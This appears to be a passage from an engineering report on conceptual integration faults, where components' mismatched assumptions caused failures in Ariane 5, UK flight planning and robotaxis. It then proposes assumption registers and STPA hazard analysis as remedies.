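4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

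The designers of the inertial unit assumed that horizontal bias was physically limited or far below the danger level. The flight planners assumed that the rocket would follow its new, faster trajectory. Each assumption was well supported in its own setting. The Board found that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it", and that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of that specification. This makes Ariane 5 the clearest of the three older cases, although the Board's summary of the cause refers to "specification and design errors in the software".

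The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause a conversion to fail. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these could not get too large. The source code did not mention this reasoning. In the Board's view, the volume of documentation then hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

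The rule that shut down both processors rested on another assumption, that any failure would be a random hardware failure. The Board described a culture in the Ariane programme that considered only such failures. If one unit breaks at random, it makes sense to switch it off and use the other. But a software design error is present in both units, so the rule switched off two pieces of healthy equipment.

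Engineers could have exposed the fault with a fairly ordinary test, by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody did, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. Engineers also simulated many complete flights, but they used software stand-ins for the inertial units, partly because they considered the real units already fully qualified and thought the simulator could not match their precision. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on earlier qualification or on past success with Ariane 4. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, it failed in the same way as it had in flight.

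### Identity: one code for two places

Before an airliner crosses Europe, the airline files a flight plan that lists waypoints along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, adds further waypoints and sends the longer version to each country concerned. In the UK, a system called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route and passes it on for display on controllers' screens.

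The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how, on the morning of 28 August 2023, FPRSA-R processed the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they appeared only among Eurocontrol's additions and not in the airline's original plan. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. FPRSA-R accepted it because the same code appeared in the original plan, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

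FPRSA-R now had a flight plan in which the aircraft left UK airspace long before entering it. It raised a critical exception and put itself into maintenance mode, so that no corrupt data could reach a controller. The backup system took over and received the same plan. As on Ariane, it ran identical software, so it also shut down, and both systems were out of action within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but it caused no safety incidents.

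Eurocontrol and the airline relied on the route to tell which place a waypoint code meant, so they saw no problem with two places sharing a code. The flight plan complied with international rules, and the industry knew that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide had duplicate codes. FPRSA-R, however, treated waypoints with the same code as the same place.

It is harder to decide whether FPRSA-R met its specification. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, had written a detailed guide to how the system should translate routes. The guide covered this situation, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. NATS wrote in its final report that the steps in the guide were "not fully formalised as requirements in their own right". The case is therefore only a partial fit, because FPRSA-R had a defect if the guide counts as part of the specification,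 but otherwise the specification had a gap.

NATS and the manufacturer also argued that no reasonable test would have found the problem. The flight plan had to meet six conditions at once, including having two identical codes, one on each side of UK airspace, and lacking the true exit point in the airline's version. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination. The review panel still expected the manufacturer to code and test the logic for handling duplicates, and NATS to check it on delivery, because NATS had identified the need for it. NATS's argument seems sound for tests based on large volumes of past traffic, which is mostly what it used. It is weaker for tests written from the guide, because a tester could have made up a plan with DVL on both sides of the country, though they would also have had to think of leaving out the exit point.

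The second mismatch that day fits the definition fully. A message switch called AMS-UK passes flight plans to FPRSA-R and keeps each one at the front of a queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. In maintenance mode, FPRSA-R cannot send acknowledgements, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the Los Angeles plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again. The switch was designed to treat a missing acknowledgement as a sign that the message still needed delivering, but in this case FPRSA-R had received the message and could not process it. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found that both systems "were operating as they were designed to do". A test that sent one impossible plan and then tried to restart FPRSA-R with the switch connected would have revealed the loop.

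NATS's engineers knew each system well separately. The manufacturer's engineers understood how the systems connected, and estimated that they found the answer within half an hour of being called. But NATS did not call them for more than four hours. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The panel also criticised the lack of a single incident manager and of clear documents on how the systems connected.

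### Category and history: the Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat.

According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication that summarised the official investigation in 2019, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and then changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the system reset its tracking of her with each change.

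A system of this kind works out how an object is moving by comparing its positions at successive moments. If a new label starts a new record, the object has only one known position and appears stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily into the car's path, but the system recorded her as a series of new objects, each with no position history. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, roughly the car's speed at that point, a car travels 100 m in 5.6 seconds but only 21 m in 1.2 seconds.

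On this account, the classifier treated a label as provisional, while the motion predictor treated a new label as a new object. Either convention could work if every part of the system used it. Engineers could check for the mismatch by replaying a recording of someone crossing a road, forcing the label to change every half second, and seeing whether the predicted path stayed the same.

But this fits the definition only in part. The public summaries do not say what each component's specification required, and part of the problem was that no component was given the task of avoiding the collision. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that investigators found the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car failed to stop because its software was not programmed to react to people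 crossing outside a crosswalk. This is closer to a false belief shared by the whole design team than to a conflict between two teams.

There was also a mismatch between the software and the operator. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. This left an attentive human as the main protection in an emergency. But Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and the system alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

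The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Investigators also criticised Uber, whose testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's claim about its own software is right, the sensors had supplied enough information in time.

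### What has happened, and what response is safe: the Cruise vehicle

In two of the cases so far, a protective response caused much of the damage. The Ariane units shut down to let a backup take over, and FPRSA-R disconnected itself to keep bad data from controllers. Whether such a response is safe depends on what has just happened, and the part that carries it out usually has to rely on information about that from another part.

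On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. It could not have predicted the first collision, and it slowed only marginally before hitting her. Its left wheel ran over her before it stopped (Carrier Management, 2024).

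The software classified the impact as a side collision, and the car started pulling over to the kerb instead of staying where it was, with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 6 m at 12.4 km/h, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, and she suffered severe injuries.

Pulling over makes sense for the type of collision the software had registered. If a driverless taxi stops in the middle of the road after another car scrapes its side, it creates a new danger, which pulling over removes. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, any movement may be deadly. Pulling over is safe only if there are no people around or beneath the car. "Side collision" was apparently taken as good enough evidence of that, but it only describes where something hit the car, not where a person is now.

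The car had other information that could have led it to stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also misjudged the car's location and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

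This case fits only partly, because the misclassification was an error inside one component and the pullover followed from it. A more accurate classifier would probably have prevented this accident. But classifiers will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether the next component acts on the label without checking it. Engineers could have found the weak point by listing the conditions for a safe pullover and identifying which component establishes each one. They could also have simulated a collision in which a person disappears from the main sensors' view and ends up under the car.

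The evidence here comes with a caveat. Cruise commissioned both external reviews: Exponent's technical analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the company's conduct. Koopman (2024) relies on both reviews to study the crash, and notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

Quinn Emanuel nevertheless blamed Cruise's failures on "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and a misunderstanding of regulatory requirements, according to Self Drive News. These failures mostly concern what happened after the crash. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but omitted that it had then dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). Partly for this reason, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended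 the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

### One vehicle against a fleet: Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service across the city and resumed it on Sunday evening.

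The events closely resemble those in the invented delivery fleet. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's statement three days later, explains that Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may occasionally request a confirmation check first. They successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the power cut produced "a concentrated spike in these requests" and a backlog. In some cases, the delayed responses added to the congestion.

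As in that example, a precaution that has little downside for a single vehicle works only while requests for human help stay occasional. Waymo has not described its staffing assumptions in these terms, but a backlog implies that more requests arrived than the company had planned for. By Waymo's account, both the vehicles and the system for answering their requests behaved as designed. The case therefore fits the definition closely, but nearly all the evidence about the inside of the system comes from Waymo. The count of 7,000 successful crossings, for instance, does not show how many vehicles had to wait, or for how long.

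Some of the taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to release particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo called the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights "the primary contributors to city-wide gridlock", in a passage quoted by eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. But the claim is about gridlock across the whole city, and Waymo accepts that its vehicles' delays made it worse on some streets.

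During the power cut, Waymo instructed its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that by 5 January 2026 the company was rolling out a fleet-wide software update that gives vehicles more context about regional outages. If a vehicle has data showing that the whole district is without power, it presumably needs to send fewer queries about individual junctions.

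The update deals with power cuts, but other events could also make a whole fleet request help at once. Philip Koopman, the engineer who studied the Cruise crash, argued in an article carried by LexisNexis that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the company can handle an earthquake properly. A company could begin such a proof by listing every reason a vehicle might contact a human. For each reason, it would then work out which events could affect all the vehicles at once, and simulate the resulting queue with the number of staff who would be on duty.

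## Writing down what each component and team assumes

An assumption register is a list of everything that passes between the parts of a system, with a note of how each side interprets it. A company can start one before it has built anything. The number of faults a register is likely to find depends on how often conflicting assumptions cause systems to fail, and the best evidence on that comes from studies of bugs.

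### What bug records show

Engineers have known for decades that many errors in control software begin with a misunderstood interface. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covers about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control. Two of the four main causes it lists involved misunderstood specifications of hardware and software interfaces, and the other two involved misunderstandings of what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do.

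Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She concentrated on the 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each one from the fault in the program back to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely.

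About half of these errors were behavioural, meaning that the software had the required function but carried it out incorrectly. Interface faults, in which software interacted incorrectly with another part of the system, were a separate group. They came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and people outside it, often the systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within the team. Common process flaws were undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that nobody had written down or passed on.

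Lutz's interface faults come fairly close to the working definition of a conceptual integration fault, but they could also include cases where a program violated a correct interface document. Her data come from two much earlier spacecraft, so the proportions are only of historical interest. The finding about communication between teams seems more likely to hold today, because it depends on how people divide work.

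Three later studies deal with software closer to today's autonomous systems. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) covers 499 bugs recorded up to July 2019 in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Two researchers separately read each fix and its discussion, assigned a root cause and then settled their differences. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) is a similar study of 221 bugs in seven systems that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a platform on which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) covers software in which a large language model plans steps and calls tools. The researchers sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 public code repositories.

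None of the three has a category for conflicting concepts. The table shows the nearest one in each.

| Study | Nearest category | Share of bugs | Match with the working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Misuse of an internal or external interface | 11 of 499 (2%) | Weak: mostly mistakes in calling other software, such as using an outdated function |
| Timperley and colleagues | Faults in the robot's model of the world | 20 of 221 (9%) | Partial: includes wrong units and coordinate frames, but also plain inaccuracies |
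| Shah and colleagues | Data schema mismatches | 28% | Weak: many are format errors, which a program can often detect when it reads the data |

These figures are weak evidence of how common conceptual integration faults are, because the researchers sorted bugs in different ways. Garcia and colleagues sorted them by the mistake developers made in the code. In mismatch A, perception measures distance from the sensor, while the planner measures it from the bumper. If Garcia and colleagues had come across this mismatch, they would have seen a fix that subtracts 1.2 m in the planner, and they might well have filed it under "incorrect numerical computation", along with ordinary arithmetic errors.

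*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driving system that works with many makes of car. About 31% of the bugs concerned the interface with different car models. Software that has to work with dozens of models, each with its own conventions, probably has more opportunities for mismatches than software for a few.

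The results from Timperley and colleagues are more informative about where such faults are and what it takes to repair them. Failures typically involved several components, but 64% of the fixes changed only one file, and more than half changed 12 lines or fewer. Mismatch A would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary defect whose effects spread. Of the 156 fixes for bugs that caused failures at start-up or while running, only 15 came with a test, so in most cases the same mistake could return unnoticed.

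Two papers from 2025 add some detail but don't settle how common such faults are. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which also studies Apollo and Autoware, links 364 of 2,473 recorded symptoms to fixes that corrected the flow of data. Some of those fixes may have repaired a misunderstanding between components, but the category describes the fix, not the cause of the bug. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identifies 364 bugs in interactions within robots or between robots and their surroundings, and analyses 121 of them. They affected every core function, from receiving a task to carrying it out. Since the sample contains only interaction bugs, it cannot show what share of all bugs they make up.

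Bug reports probably also miss some conceptual mismatches, because people tend to report crashes and error messages, and a mismatch may produce neither. When Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners about their list of faults, 84% said it covered the faults they had met, but some suggested adding semantic failures and coordination problems between agents. In one listed fault that is fairly close to the working definition, Microsoft's AutoGen framework reported the wrong token usage for a language model because its count did not match how the model provider divides text into tokens.

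In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe a type of software failure in which every component works as expected but the components do not pass each other critical information. They draw on reports on about 450 deployments of an underwater robot called Sentry. They do not count these failures separately, and the most common failures in their data were in hardware, such as flooded sensors.

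All these classifications involve judgement. When Timperley and colleagues relabelled 30 of their bugs, they found a missing or wrong label on six. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged AI-generated explanations for 12 past incidents involving driverless mining trucks. Although both could compare the explanations with the known fix, one accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases and the other in only four. Given this much disagreement, differences of a few percentage points between bug studies are probably not worth interpreting.

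### Making the register

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every signal, command and shared word that crosses a boundary between components or teams.
2. Have each side separately write down what it assumes about each item.
3. Compare the answers.
4. Record every difference, with a person responsible for it and a check that will show whether it has gone.

The first step has to include people. A remote operator may press "resume" to mean "continue if the way is clear", while the vehicle treats it as "continue, because I have checked that the way is clear". Shared words belong on the list even if no message contains them. "Blocked", "clear" and "arrived" appear in requirements, training manuals and telephone calls, and two teams can use the same word for years without noticing that they mean different things by it.

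For each item, both sides answer six questions:

- **Meaning.** What does this tell the receiver about the world, or what does it tell the receiver to do?
- **Unit.** Is the number in metres, centimetres, seconds or something else?
- **Reference point.** Where does the measurement start, in which coordinate frame, or by whose clock?
- **Time of validity.** When was this true, and for how long may the receiver rely on it?
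- **Range.** What values can the sender produce, and what values can the receiver handle?
- **Behaviour when missing.** What does the sender do if it has no value, and what does the receiver do if nothing arrives?

The range question should cover the values that can occur, not only those the specification allows. Lutz draws this distinction in her guidelines, and the horizontal velocity on Ariane 5 shows why it matters. Questions about time and missing data are easy to forget because the answers rarely appear in a message's format. In one of the ROS bugs, a program reported a robot's joint positions without a timestamp, so the receiving programs ignored the reports as out of date. In another, a program that asked for a setting under the wrong name could receive a default value instead of an error.

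Teams should answer separately because a joint meeting tends to produce one agreed sentence, often from whoever speaks first. Once they have answered, they need to talk to each other. Lutz recommends informal communication between teams and advises projects to "modularize responsibility" but not communication about the system.

The work is tedious but doesn't take very long. If 40 items cross a boundary and two teams each answer six questions about every item, they write 480 answers. At three minutes each, the answers take 24 hours of work, plus the time to compare them. A large system has many such boundaries, so it makes sense to begin with items that can start, stop or steer the vehicle, and with boundaries between teams that rarely meet.

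### Two worked entries

The table shows how the teams from the invented delivery fleet might answer questions about the distance that perception sends to the planner. The last row was unnecessary in the original example, which assumed that every scan succeeded.

| Question | Perception team | Planning team | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Distance to the nearest obstacle | Room left before the vehicle touches the nearest obstacle | No |
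| Unit | Metres | Metres | Yes |
| Reference point | The sensor | The front bumper | No, they differ by 1.2 m |
| Time of validity | The moment of the scan, at most 0.1 s before the message arrives | Up to 0.1 s old, which the 0.5 s reaction time allows for | Yes |
| Range | 1.5 to 80 m | 0 to 80 m | No |
| Behaviour when missing | Repeats the last value for up to 1 s, then sends nothing | Orders a stop if no message arrives for 0.3 s | No |

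The third row shows the known mismatch, but the last two show problems that nobody was looking for. The sensor cannot detect anything within 1.5 m of itself, which includes the first 0.3 m in front of the bumper. This hardly matters while the vehicle is moving, since it should stop well before an obstacle is that close. But a parked vehicle could set off without detecting a child crouching directly in front of it.

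The last row is worse because two reasonable choices together delay the response. Repeating a value covers a brief glitch, and stopping after 0.3 s of silence handles a dead sensor. But if the sensor fails while the vehicle is moving at 8 m/s, the planner continues for 1 s on an old distance and then waits another 0.3 s before ordering a stop. The vehicle travels 10.4 m in that time, whereas the planning team expected 2.4 m.

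The second entry is the label "stationary", which perception attaches to some objects. The planner plans paths past these objects without leaving room for them to move.

| Question | Perception team | Planning team | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The object's measured speed is below 0.5 m/s | The object will not move | No |
| Unit | Metres per second for the limit; the label itself is yes or no | Yes or no | Yes |
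| Reference point | Speed relative to the road | Speed relative to the road | Yes |
| Time of validity | The moment of measurement | Until the vehicle has passed | No |
| Range | Anything from a wall to a person walking very slowly | Walls, bins and parked cars | No |
| Behaviour when missing | A new object is "stationary" until a second scan gives it a speed | The team had not considered this | No |

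Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s and is 20 m from a man with a walking frame, so it will reach him in 2.5 s. He is moving towards its path at 0.4 m/s, so perception labels him stationary, but he covers 1 m in that time. If the planner has left a gap of 0.8 m, the vehicle hits him.

No speed limit for the "stationary" label will solve this problem, because the label describes the present and the planner uses it as a prediction. Lowering the limit to 0.1 m/s would keep anyone labelled stationary from moving more than 0.25 m in that time only if they didn't speed up. A woman waiting at the kerb has a speed of zero, but if she steps out at a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she covers 3.5 m before the vehicle arrives. The last row matters as well, because treating an object without a movement history as stationary was part of what went wrong in Tempe.

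With the answers side by side, the teams can decide what to do and fill in the register itself.

| Difference | Decision | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance starts at the sensor or at the bumper | The planner subtracts the offset for each vehicle model | Head of planning | Park with the bumper 5.0 m from a wall; the planner must show 5.0 m |
| Objects closer than 0.3 m to the bumper are invisible | Add a short-range sensor | Head of vehicle hardware | Put a box 0.2 m in front of the bumper; the vehicle must not set off |
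| Repeated values hide a failed sensor | Perception stops repeating values | Head of perception | Disconnect the sensor on a test track; the planner must order a stop within 0.3 s |
| "Stationary" is a measurement or a prediction | Perception sends the speed and its age instead of the label; a separate program predicts movement | Chief systems engineer | Simulate a pedestrian who stands still and then steps out; the planner must leave enough room |

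The owner should be a named person with the authority to make the change, since two teams that share responsibility for a difference can easily leave it to each other. Ingram and colleagues make a similar point about separately owned systems, such as the ambulance service and its call centre. If either system could catch an error, their owners often need to agree in advance who is responsible for detecting it and starting the recovery.

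Each check specifies an action and a result so that someone outside both teams can carry it out. Software can do some of the comparison, such as checking units, once the answers are machine-readable.

### Glossaries, ontologies and other aids

Most projects start with some documents that already contain part of the register, though each kind covers a different part.

A **glossary** gives each shared word one definition. It suits words like "stationary" that appear in code, meetings and operators' instructions. A good entry also rules out the likely misreading: "Speed below 0.5 m/s at the moment of measurement. Does not mean that the object will stay where it is." But a glossary would probably not have prevented mismatch A, because people rarely look up a word as familiar as "distance".

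An **interface document** lists the messages between two components, with the type, unit and range of each field. The answers to the six questions belong there, and mismatch A would be visible if the document had a space for the reference point. But the sender's team often writes the document alone, so the receiver's assumptions are missing and can't be compared with the sender's. Software may also fail to follow a correct document. In the Mars Climate Orbiter mission, one program used a different unit from the one specified.

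The ROS community has published general conventions covering some of these assumptions. For example, distances are in metres, angles are in radians, and the x-axis of a robot's body points forwards. But Timperley and colleagues found that nodes rely heavily on conventions and assumptions that usually nobody enforces or checks. ROS does check the type of each message, but it identifies communication channels by text names, so a misspelt name typically goes undetected until the robot is running.

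An **ontology** is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, written so that a program can reason about it. Suppose the teams enter three statements: a stationary object keeps its position while the vehicle passes, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is a stationary object, and this pedestrian steps into the road while the vehicle passes. A reasoning program will report a contradiction. In an ontology with several hundred terms, the program could find conflicts that people would not have the patience to look for.

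However, the program can only work with what people have entered. If the ontology only lists "stationary" as one of several states of motion, both teams can use it and keep their own interpretations. An ontology is also expensive to build and maintain, so it makes most sense for organisations that integrate many systems in the same domain, and a spreadsheet would be more useful to a small fleet operator.

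An **operational design domain** states the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Engineers commonly describe a road vehicle's domain in terms of scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and darkness), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Stating the domain helps most with the range question. If the domain includes rain, the braking team has to provide figures for wet roads and the planning team has to use them. If it includes a city-wide power cut, the vehicle and operations teams both have to say what they expect to happen, and they can then calculate the queue in mismatch B.

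Descriptions of the operating domain usually cover the whole vehicle, but comparing the conditions each component can handle often reveals more. A camera model trained only on daytime images does not belong in a vehicle that delivers at night, even if everyone has signed the same domain description. Because these descriptions cover the outside world, they also omit facts about the vehicle itself, such as that the sensor sits 1.2 m behind the bumper.

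The **levels of conceptual interoperability** describe how deeply two systems agree. Andreas Tolk and other simulation researchers developed them from 2003 onwards to connect simulations that different groups had written for different purposes. The later version has seven levels. The examples here come from the delivery vehicle.

| Level | What the two systems share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing | Perception and the planner have no connection |
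| 1. Technical | A working link | Bytes from perception reach the planner |
| 2. Syntactic | A common format | The planner finds a number in the distance field |
| 3. Semantic | The meaning of the data | Both sides take the number as metres from the sensor |
| 4. Pragmatic | The way the receiver uses the data | Perception's designers know that the planner brakes on this number |
| 5. Dynamic | How the data and their effects change over time | Both sides know how old the number can be and what happens when the sensor fails |
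| 6. Conceptual | The assumptions and simplifications behind each model | Both sides know that perception leaves out objects less than 10 cm high |

Mismatch A fails at level 3. "Stationary" is harder to place. Once the perception team publishes its limit of 0.5 m/s, the planning team knows what the label means. The planner may still use the label as a prediction, so the agreement fails at level 4 or 5. The scale is a useful reminder that a successful connection test only shows agreement up to level 2. However, it does not identify which assumptions conflict, and teams can argue at length about which level they have reached.

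For most projects, the interface document is probably the best place to keep the register. A glossary can define the terms, and teams can use the operational design domain to find difficult conditions to ask about.

### When the concepts come from training labels

The perception team in the example could answer the question about "stationary" by looking up the limit in the code. If a learned model assigns the label, the code may contain no such limit. Which objects the model labels as pedestrians depends partly on the written instructions for the people who labelled the training pictures, partly on how those people interpreted the instructions, and partly on which pictures the team happened to collect.

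Some annotators may label a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, others as a cyclist. The planner may predict that cyclists follow the lane at 4 m/s and that pedestrians walk in any direction at 1.4 m/s, so the label changes where it predicts she will be.

Labels can also unintentionally refer to different periods of time. An annotator working from recorded video can skip ahead, see that a car never moves and label it "parked". The model learns to predict that label from what is currently visible, so its "parked" is partly a guess about the future. The "stationary" label in the same message may just be a speed measurement. A planner that treats the two as synonyms will sometimes make mistakes that neither definition would suggest.

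For a learned component, the register therefore also needs the labelling instructions and their version, the sources of the training pictures, and the cases on which annotators disagreed. It needs a test too, because the instructions show what the team wanted, which may differ from what the model learned. The two teams could choose 50 borderline pictures, such as pictures of people with bicycles, in wheelchairs or half hidden by a van. Each team would write down the output it expects for each picture before they run the model.

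The results distinguish model errors from conceptual mismatches between teams. If both teams expected "pedestrian" and the model outputs "cyclist", the teams agree on the concept and the model needs more work. If the teams expected different labels, they have a conceptual mismatch whatever the model outputs. Fifty pictures can't reveal every peculiarity of a model, but they are more informative than a one-line definition.

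Confidence scores need their own entry. A planning team may read a score of 0.9 as "right nine times out of ten", but a learned model may be right more or less often than its score suggests. Language models' confidence values are poorly calibrated, so when Seegers and colleagues used such models to investigate mining-truck incidents, they had a separate model compare the explanations instead of letting the models score their own. In a vehicle, the perception team could check its scores by grouping past detections by score and counting how many in each group were correct.

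Retraining can change a concept without changing the message format. If the company revises its instructions so that people pushing bicycles always count as pedestrians, the next version of the model may send "pedestrian" where the old one sent "cyclist", and every interface check will still pass. The teams should rerun the borderline pictures after each retraining and treat any changed answer as a change to the interface.

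### How a register goes wrong

Teams are most likely to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. A planning team that has only ever worked with distances measured from the bumper will not think of this as an assumption. Lutz found something similar for requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from a failure to recognise a requirement involved a requirement that was missing altogether. She also cites Nancy Leveson's list of common but often false assumptions about control software, including that the specification is correct, that people can realistically predict the environment in which the software will run, and that they can specify the right behaviour for all circumstances.

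Asking people to list their assumptions rarely brings out the obvious ones, so it's better to ask for a number in a specific situation. For example, a question might be, "The vehicle is parked with its bumper 5.0 m from a wall. What distance do you expect in the message?" The perception team might answer 6.2 m and the planning team 5.0 m, even though both would have defined the field as "distance to the nearest obstacle". Someone new to the project can be good at writing such questions because they don't yet know which ones seem too obvious to ask.

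A busy planning team may fill in its half of the register by pasting text from perception's interface document. Every row then agrees, but the register is useless because both halves record the perception team's assumptions. Identical wording should therefore make a reviewer suspicious. If both teams copied a figure from the same supplier's data sheet, it should still be checked by measurement, since it may be wrong.

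A register that was correct when the teams wrote it can also go out of date. Timperley and colleagues attributed 37 of the 221 bugs they studied at least partly to a change in one component that the rest of the code did not handle. That is almost twice as many as they attributed to faults in the robot's model of the world. The changes included new hardware, new firmware and new versions of other software. Shah and colleagues identified "dependency drift" as the root cause of about 22% of faults in agentic systems. In one case, tests of AutoGen's assistants began to fail after OpenAI changed its API.

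Physical changes are easy to overlook because they may not appear in any software record. On one dive, the Sentry robot carried an additional methane sensor on the fitting its crew used for recovery. According to the dive report that Thierauf and Scheutz quote, the sensor caused uneven drag, and the robot had trouble holding its course at speeds above 0.6 m/s. The operators limited later surveys to that speed. Whoever attached the sensor presumably thought of it as a scientific instrument, but it also changed the shape of the vehicle that the control software had to steer.

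One protection is to tie each entry to particular versions of both components and of the vehicle they run on. If any of the three changes, the entry goes back to its owner, who must repeat the check or explain in writing why the change makes no difference. Lutz recommends telling both developers and testers about changes to requirements, because a change that seems to involve one team often affects others later. For the delivery vehicle, moving the sensor 30 cm forwards would reopen the first entry. Otherwise the planner would keep subtracting 1.2 m when the true offset was 0.9 m, and the vehicle would stop 30 cm earlier than intended. The early stop is harmless in itself, but if somebody trims the safety margin to remove the extra gap and then installs the same software on a vehicle with the sensor in its old position, that vehicle will stop 30 cm later than intended.

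## Hazard analysis of the control structure

An assumption register works best when two teams give different answers to the same question. It is less likely to catch mismatch B, in which the vehicle team expects prompt help and the operations team expects independent requests, because these expectations don't contradict each other as written. Analysts can find such a conflict by starting from the harm they want to prevent and working back to the commands that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues developed, is a method for doing this.

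### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a matter of keeping a system's behaviour within limits, whether or not any part of it has broken. An analysis has four steps:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. It has to be something the designers can prevent, so bad weather is not a hazard for an airliner, but flying too close to another aircraft is.
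2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of controllers, which may be people, programs or organisations, and of what they control. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, called control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. The diagram shows who has authority over what, not how the wires run.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard if the controller did not give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or kept it up too long.
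4. **Identify loss scenarios.** A scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a safe command would not have its intended effect.

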